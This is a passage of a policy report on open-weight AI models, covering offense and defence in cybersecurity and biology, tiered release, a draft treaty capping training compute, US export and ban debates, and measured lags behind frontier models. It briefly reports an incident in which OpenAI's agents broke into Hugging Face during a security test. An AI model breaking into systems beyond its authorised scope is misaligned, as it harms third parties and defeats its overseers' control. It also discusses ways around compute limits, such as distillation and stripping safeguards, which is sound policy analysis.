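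The letter's argument works best for cybersecurity. When defenders find a flaw in a program, they can fix it once and send the fix to millions of computers within hours. The attacker then has to find another flaw. Sanfilippo adds that restricting access can hinder defenders instead of attackers. The maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, miss bugs they could otherwise find when they are left out of the programmes through which AI companies share their strongest security models. Determined attackers may get into those programmes anyway, or train an open model to do the same work.

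That last possibility also counts against him, because his attackers are using open weights. A fix protects only the computers on which someone installs it. A hospital that updates its software once a year can stay exposed for months after volunteers fix a flaw, while an attacker can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. Wide access therefore probably helps the defenders of well-run systems but hurts the owners of neglected ones.

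Amodei uses biology as an example on the other side. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending people against it would take years at best. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Giving every vaccine laboratory the same model might speed up vaccine design, but companies would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

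*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. Its author starts with a strong preference for open source but thinks that attackers will eventually gain far more than defenders, because even if people learn to protect infrastructure, they can't do much to upgrade the human body. But the author also thinks people worry too much about terrorists and not enough about something like North Korea becoming able to kill billions. If that is right, the limits on fine-tuning large models are less reassuring, because a state can afford the chips.

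The letter's signatories seem to be right about much of cybersecurity and Amodei about biology, so a single rule for all dangerous capabilities would be a mistake. Amodei wants developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly hospitals install updates or a country can make vaccines. Tse and colleagues therefore count a society's resilience as part of the threshold. By their reasoning, the same model might be safe to release only when defences are strong.

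### Accidents and leaks inside laboratories

Sanfilippo thinks people in this dispute are looking for danger in the wrong place. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or misjudging how powerful it is. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. Nobody had released the weights of the models involved. He calls the outcome "a joke" and cares more about how it happened.

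Tse and colleagues give Sanfilippo some indirect support. Their framework leaves out loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But Sanfilippo's claim is about accidents, and the first accident could well happen in a laboratory even if the worst deliberate attack later came from someone with a downloaded model.

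He also argues that leaks matter more than releases. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it and make it as available as an open one. He says that open models come out only after testing, and after similar closed models have been available for some time. A leaked model might be newer and less tested, so this is a good argument for better security at laboratories. It is a much weaker argument for publishing weights, because that certainly makes them available to everyone, whereas a leak might never happen. The testing also varies a lot. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of it, without presenting comparable evaluations.

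Sanfilippo worries most that a few chief executives make choices for all of humanity without the background or legitimacy to do it. He wants governments to recognize a joint safety organization with experts from around the world. Amodei, one of those executives, also wants outside tests, so the two men are closer on this than the tone of the reply suggests.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued in 2024 that tests of an open model should measure its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what people can do with existing tools. Tse and colleagues include marginal risk in their framework.

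The table shows how this works for 1,000 people a year who attempt some kind of attack. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| Release helps attackers only | 1,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| Release also helps defenders | 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| Release helps attackers and attracts new ones | 2,000 | 0.15% | 3.0 |

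In the second row, the marginal risk is half an attack a year, because one of the 1.5 attacks would have happened without the release. In the third row, the marginal risk is negative, as the signatories of the July letter would expect in cybersecurity. The last row is closer to what Amodei fears in biology, where AI might let people attempt something they couldn't have tried before.

The method depends on an accurate baseline. Suppose a closed model can already help with an attack, but its developer catches most people who ask for that help. A criminal can't rely on the model, so it shouldn't count in full as an existing tool. An open model with the same ability could therefore add a lot of risk.

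OpenAI used this kind of comparison for gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that the model wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than others, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues call the approach sensible but complain that the standard keeps changing and that no outsider oversaw the decision.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in risk. If each of five releases makes successful attacks 10 per cent more common than they were after the previous one, each developer can truthfully say that its model added only a little, but attacks will have become about 61 per cent more common. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the total from time to time as well as each release. They also say that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically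 with existing tools, so people often argue about marginal risk without having measured it.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues are among several authors who have tried to keep the benefits of openness while holding back the most dangerous models. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and think developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. In some fields, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. Developers would have to meet a higher standard than under a marginal risk test. When nobody knows whether a model adds much danger, a developer following this proposal would wait, while one who requires proof of added harm before withholding a model might release it.

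Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk would stay acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers, approved users or customers of an API.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

They say an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

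Such a delay makes most sense in cybersecurity, where a few months could be enough for the vetted partners to find and fix many flaws. It helps much less in biology if preparing a defence takes years. The choice there is closer to publishing or not publishing, unless developers can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Restricted access also brings back the problem of exclusive access, because somebody has to decide who counts as a verified user. A security agency would probably pass, while a small newspaper or an opposition party might not, and a president who wanted to weaken them could pressure whoever keeps the list. Restricting access for a few months is a small sacrifice for safety, but restricting it permanently would leave the newspaper and the party with only the weaker models while the government had the stronger ones. It might also fail to contain the weights, which is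 what happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked.

Tiers also fail if one capable developer ignores them. If Z.AI holds a model back and a competitor publishes an equally dangerous one, criminals can download the competitor's. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei likewise writes that mandatory testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks the Party might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

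## Could the world limit AI development if weights are open?

A worldwide agreement could deal with a competitor that publishes a dangerous model after everyone else has held back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization, has drafted one. It thinks artificial superintelligence, by which it means AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the draft's fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead other countries in halting AI progress, possibly for decades. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons,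 but the newer draft is more useful here because it deals with weights that people have already downloaded.

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. So they limit the computing used in training, measured in operations, or single calculations by a chip. The table shows their rules and how long each amount of computing would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rules would require any larger cluster to be kept in an inspected building.

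| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Only with inspectors' approval | A week to ten weeks |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | New models only with approval; no further training of existing models | Ten weeks to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The ban starts below models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴.

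Inspectors would catch illegal training by tracking chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, though finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them.

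Open weights make little difference to this part of the plan. Moonshot needs a lot of chips to train a model whether or not it publishes the weights. An inspector who stops the training also prevents the release, which may be why none of the fifteen articles separately bans publishing weights. But a company that had finished a model before the agreement began could apparently still publish it.

### Copies that people already have

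By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using these open models.

The limit on chips would restrict some of this use by accident. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560, so nobody could fit the whole model on uninspected chips. Users would have to compress it further or accept very slow answers. The limit wouldn't restrict the use of gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single H100.

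People could also run K3 legally in an inspected data centre. Inspectors there would look for training, which they can recognize partly because chips exchange far more data during training than when answering questions. Telling a dangerous question from a harmless one is much harder. The draft therefore depends on governments stopping development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments would need more invasive controls on use. Those controls could begin with the developer if the model were closed, but would have to cover every machine that could run it if it were open.

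### Fine-tuning and distillation

The draft lets people go on modifying old models, up to 10²³ operations. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of harmful examples. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the job needs about

6 × 405 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about a four-hundredth of the reporting threshold. If a government continued pretraining the same model on 10 billion tokens of its national language, it would need a thousand times as much computing, or 2.4 × 10²² operations. It would therefore need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. Limits on computing can prevent large improvements to a downloaded model, but they can't stop people from removing its safeguards. They could also hinder projects that countries start for the sake of sovereignty.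 The agreement's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, and language projects might well qualify.

Developers could get around the limits through distillation. The draft counts only the operations that change a model's parameters. If Kimi K3 writes millions of answers to train a smaller model, the operations K3 uses to write them count as use, not training. Inspectors would see those answers, and could object, only if the smaller model's training took more than 10²² operations.

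Better training methods would weaken the limits too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, someone with 16 uninspected chips could do in a week what takes 10²⁴ operations now. They therefore want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including publishing or teaching it. This would greatly affect open developers, since laboratories such as DeepSeek publish their methods along with their weights. The draft also restricts research into training a model across many small, scattered clusters, which some open-source developers hope will end their dependence on big data centres.

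### American law on published weights

The United States tried a much narrower control in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. But the rule exempted published weights, because the department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one was free. So each stronger open model would have exempted more closed models. The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

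Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, such as chips. An article in Just Security is more pessimistic, suggesting that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers everywhere can build on open releases. Even so, buying time is the main purpose of a limit on training.

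Congress could instead require a licence before a developer publishes weights, but the courts might strike this down as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to protect free speech either way. The treaty's ban on publishing research would raise a similar problem. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if private researchers produced it. It is unclear whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

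### Would a ban on Chinese models work?

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, interprets these statements as a coordinated signal. He also repeats a claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the administration for a ban on open weights every three to five months, but this rests on one anonymous Axios source and is weak evidence. Moonshot published the weights anyway on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

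American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to foreign organizations on the Entity List. Adding Moonshot to the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but wouldn't by itself stop an American business from running K3.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer seems to depend on whom the ban covers. The government could easily forbid its own agencies to use Chinese models, since it controls what they buy. It could also forbid cloud companies to host them, which would cut off most users of a model as large as K3 but few users of a small one. A ban on private copies would be nearly impossible to enforce, because officials would have to search people's computers and might not recognize a Chinese model that somebody had fine-tuned and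 renamed.

None of this would hinder criminals much. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, says that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban could also hurt defenders. Uren describes how Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face needed a model that week, so it ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. American laboratories could fix this particular problem by giving vetted defenders better access.

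There is also an economic case against a ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favors mandatory safety testing for models from any country instead of a ban, which is close to Amodei's position.

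In November 2026, two House committees published a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese open models. The report recommends chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and help for American open-weight developers, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Uren likes the last idea best and finds the report vague about specific security risks. Members of both parties were also pushing for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Controls on chips and distillation take effect before a model is released, when governments still have some leverage.

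### Would China join?

No treaty of this kind could work without China. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) cites American media reports, not officially confirmed, that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's teams had put the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors on the agenda for the leaders' 2026 summit in Beijing. The article presents open models as a promising subject for cooperation because researchers in either country can inspect published weights without having to trust the other side. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the two countries start by agreeing on standards for open weights and biological weapons.

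Easy inspection would be an advantage for such a standard. But outsiders can inspect weights only after the developer has published them, which is too late to prevent the release.

China also has reasons to keep releasing models. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, the Atlantic Council reports. He also welcomed a new World AI Cooperation Organization that 29 countries had set up the day before. Uren doubts China's enthusiasm for open models will last as they become better at hacking. Beijing was reportedly already considering export controls of its own.

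### Who would be left in charge

Critics say limits protect whoever is already ahead. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, argues for example that Amodei's proposals favour those who already own the computing power.

The complaint applies even more strongly to the draft treaty. Companies could keep running their existing closed models, including ones trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, but nobody could legally train a rival from scratch on that scale. Open models might never catch up while the agreement lasted, and closed developers could keep charging for their more capable models. A government would get access to another country's model only if the owner agreed. An appendix mentions pooling resources so that more nations can benefit from AI, but none of the articles requires it. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's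 decisions. Any country that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Publishing the weights would give more people the model, but then nobody could stop it if it proved dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open. It adds that most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out treat this as collateral damage.

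Support for this treaty depends largely on which danger someone takes more seriously. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and people who agree may accept an American and Chinese veto. For people who mainly fear monopoly and foreign dependence, this treaty would make both worse. Governments could lift a limit later, whereas they can't undo a release. But the United States and China might be reluctant to lift a limit that kept them ahead.

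## How far open models trail the frontier, measured and forecast

The gap between open and closed models affects what closed developers can charge, how good a model an opposition newspaper can fall back on, and how long defenders have before a dangerous capability reaches everyone. It keeps changing, though a treaty that froze AI development might hold it at its current size. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months.

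### Matching scores to dates

Researchers measure the lag by testing an open model, finding the first closed model that did at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis builds from a set of hard benchmarks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, and the lag doesn't measure that gap.

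The lag also grows between releases. If an open model comes out three months behind and no better one follows for two months, the lag grows to five months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore averages the lag across days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better.

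The scores are uncertain, so Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This test is generous, because a model that is probably a bit worse can still pass. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

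Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, though the lag varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

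### American and British government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), got a much longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI uses a scale on which a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. It estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as models that were only two months old. CAISI's eight-month estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results,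 and two of them weren't public.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking only, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

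CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking skills, but in overall ability it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. An American agency might have reasons to play down a Chinese model, but the British tests of short hacking tasks also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6.

How far Kimi K3 trails the frontier depends heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis' index, it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. That seems too short even by Artificial Analysis' index, which already included Fable 5 by 17 June, 29 days before Moonshot announced K3 and 40 days before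 it published the weights.

K3 did far worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models scored about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes don't give a lag in months, but CAISI had earlier measured GPT-5.5, from April, at about 41 per cent on the same benchmark, which suggests a lag of roughly three months or more.

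Other estimates use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking-specific version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test based on photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

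| Source | Date or period | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
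| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight, although a single match could be luck.

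Easy tests also make models look closer than they are. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. But if V4 already solves nine out of ten questions on a test, GPT-5.5 can solve at most one more in ten. V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

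Distillation might make a model look close to the frontier in some areas and leave it far behind in others. The Decoder suggests it as an explanation for K3's weak hacking scores. A model trained on a closed model's answers learns most about the questions its developer asked, and closed models often refuse to write attacks. But Moonshot denies the distillation charge, and a developer could get the same pattern by prioritizing coding over hacking.

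The measured lag also starts only when outsiders can test the closed model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it internally and starts selling it in March, and an open model matches it in July. Researchers will record a lag of four months, although the laboratory had the capability six months before the open model did. Epoch names unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

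Other errors can make open models look worse than they are. People who test open models often rent them from other companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that faulty hosting may lower the models' scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 and GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores. UK AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

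Benchmarks also miss much of what people do at work. R1 matched o1 on reasoning benchmarks, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model can come close to the frontier on benchmarks well before it is useful. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that open models have nearly caught up in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but still trail in reasoning, finding details in long documents and complex tasks with many steps.

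Nearly all these estimates concern the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. For a small newspaper with one computer, the lag of smaller models may be more relevant. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

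### From months to capability

A four-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. The table estimates the capability gap that each lag implies, assuming that closed models gain about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, roughly their pace since 2024, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months. Task length means the time a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The gaps are calculated from these two rates, not measured.

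| Lag | Gap on Epoch's index | Task length for open models if closed ones manage 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 points | 8.5 hours |
| 4 months | 5 points | 6 hours |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 4.2 hours |
| 8 months | 10 points | 3 hours |

Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, but its four-month lag implies a gap of only 5. Most of the difference is probably due to the generous test behind the four-month figure, which counts an open model as caught up while its score is still lower. The stricter test gives a lag of six months, which implies a gap of 7.5 points, so six months is the better figure for converting Epoch's lag into a capability gap.

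The task lengths are less certain. Mozilla estimates that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if open models lag by four months, their task length would be 60 per cent of closed models' instead of half.

### Forecasts

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through open models' lag on Artificial Analysis' index since mid-2024. As of June 2026, the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this forecast very seriously. He repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days dates from 3 December itself. The flat trend came closer to it than the falling one, though 93 days is shorter than Dborin's average and most other estimates.

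Mozilla's growth rates imply a later date for a tie. Mozilla estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, open models start at about 57 per cent of closed models' task length. If both rates held, open models would catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. This is an extrapolation from Mozilla's numbers, not Mozilla's own forecast. Its weakness is that developers who catch up by copying closed models would have nothing left to copy once they drew level.

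Forecasts for hacking concern when open models will match particular frontier models. In June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning from Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, that open models were perhaps only five to seven months behind. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April, so that lag would bring open models to their level between September and November. UK AISI is more cautious in its published analysis, saying that the lags it measured don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. K3's results in July also suggest that open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest attacks.

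All these forecasts assume that strong developers keep publishing weights.

### What could widen or narrow the lag

Rising training costs are the most familiar reason to expect a wider lag, and they will widen it when open developers can no longer afford to follow the frontier. But following costs less than leading. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. CAISI found the two models about equally capable, so DeepSeek may have needed only about a seventh of the computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, eight months of progress would account for about a twofold reduction. Distillation, unusually good engineering or an error in the estimates could explain the rest.

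The lag could grow much faster if developers stopped publishing their models' weights. In April 2026, Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a closed service. On Epoch's index it scored 155.1, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have been about two months on that day. Governments could also increase the lag by restricting releases, as China has considered doing, or by cutting off open developers' supply of chips.

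AI that speeds up AI research could widen the capability gap even if the lag stayed the same. If closed laboratories used their newest models to double their pace to 30 index points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 10 points instead of 5. Open developers would have to double their own pace, using older models, to keep the lag at four months.

Distillation, by contrast, can shorten the lag, but only after a closed model goes on sale. Companies can't copy a model's answers while a laboratory is still using it in private, so distillation can't remove that part of the lag. Laboratories would lengthen the lag again if they caught copiers sooner or sold their best models only to trusted customers.

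New entrants reduce the lag only if they release the best open model. Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it didn't reduce the lag. Amazon could matter more later if the Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, because it would be an American source of new open models and has more money and chips than most developers.

### What a constant lag means for power

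With a constant lag, closed developers have a monopoly on each new ability for a few months, and by the time it ends they have a newer ability to sell. In the earlier price formula, the difference between what the closed and open models are worth is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the closed model's value grows. If a firm's best closed model becomes worth $3 more each month, a four-month lag lets its developer charge $12 more than the open model costs to run. If the value grows by $6 a month, the developer can charge $24 more, although the lag hasn't changed. (These figures are invented.)

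This premium disappears once an open model does a job well enough. Even if the lag stays constant, buyers can therefore gradually stop depending on closed developers for ordinary work. But a bank that needs the newest model, because its attackers will want it too, remains just as dependent.

The lag is one more reason open weights would hinder a slow executive coup more than a fast military one. In a coup that took several years, opponents using open models would stay perhaps eight months behind the best models companies sell. But plotters who needed only a few weeks could finish before any open model matched their newest ability.

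The same lag delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. UK AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to closed models can prepare. Defenders should plan on the shortest credible lag, since attackers need only one good open model. A ministry choosing an open model for its own work should instead expect the longer lags measured in private tests. The window has already closed for some attacks. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

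A few extra months of lag make much less difference in biology, where defences take years. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, people recognize the danger immediately, and a vaccine takes three years from that day. If an open model matches the ability eight months later, the public would be unprotected for 28 months after the open release. With a lag of four months, it would be unprotected for 32.

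## Who downloads, uses and earns from open models

An open model that is a few months behind the best models can still hold down prices, but only if customers would switch to it. Developers downloaded open models from the website Hugging Face more than two billion times between 2020 and 2025. Yet on one marketplace where customers can pay for open or closed models, more than 95 per cent of spending in 2025 went to closed ones.

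### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It covered the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which made up less than half of the site's 1.88 million models but 97.6 per cent of downloads.

Many downloads are made automatically by software, without anyone using the model. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M to test itself. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day. For their main comparisons, they also excluded downloads of any model more than a year old.

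Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads of open models. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 downloads started to become more concentrated again, this time among Chinese companies.

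| Who published the model | Share of downloads since 2020 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

China's lead over the United States is narrow, and more than half of the recent downloads have no country attached because the researchers assigned countries only to organizations. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that write text, the kind used in chatbots. Image generators and small models that sort or search text each had a slightly larger share.

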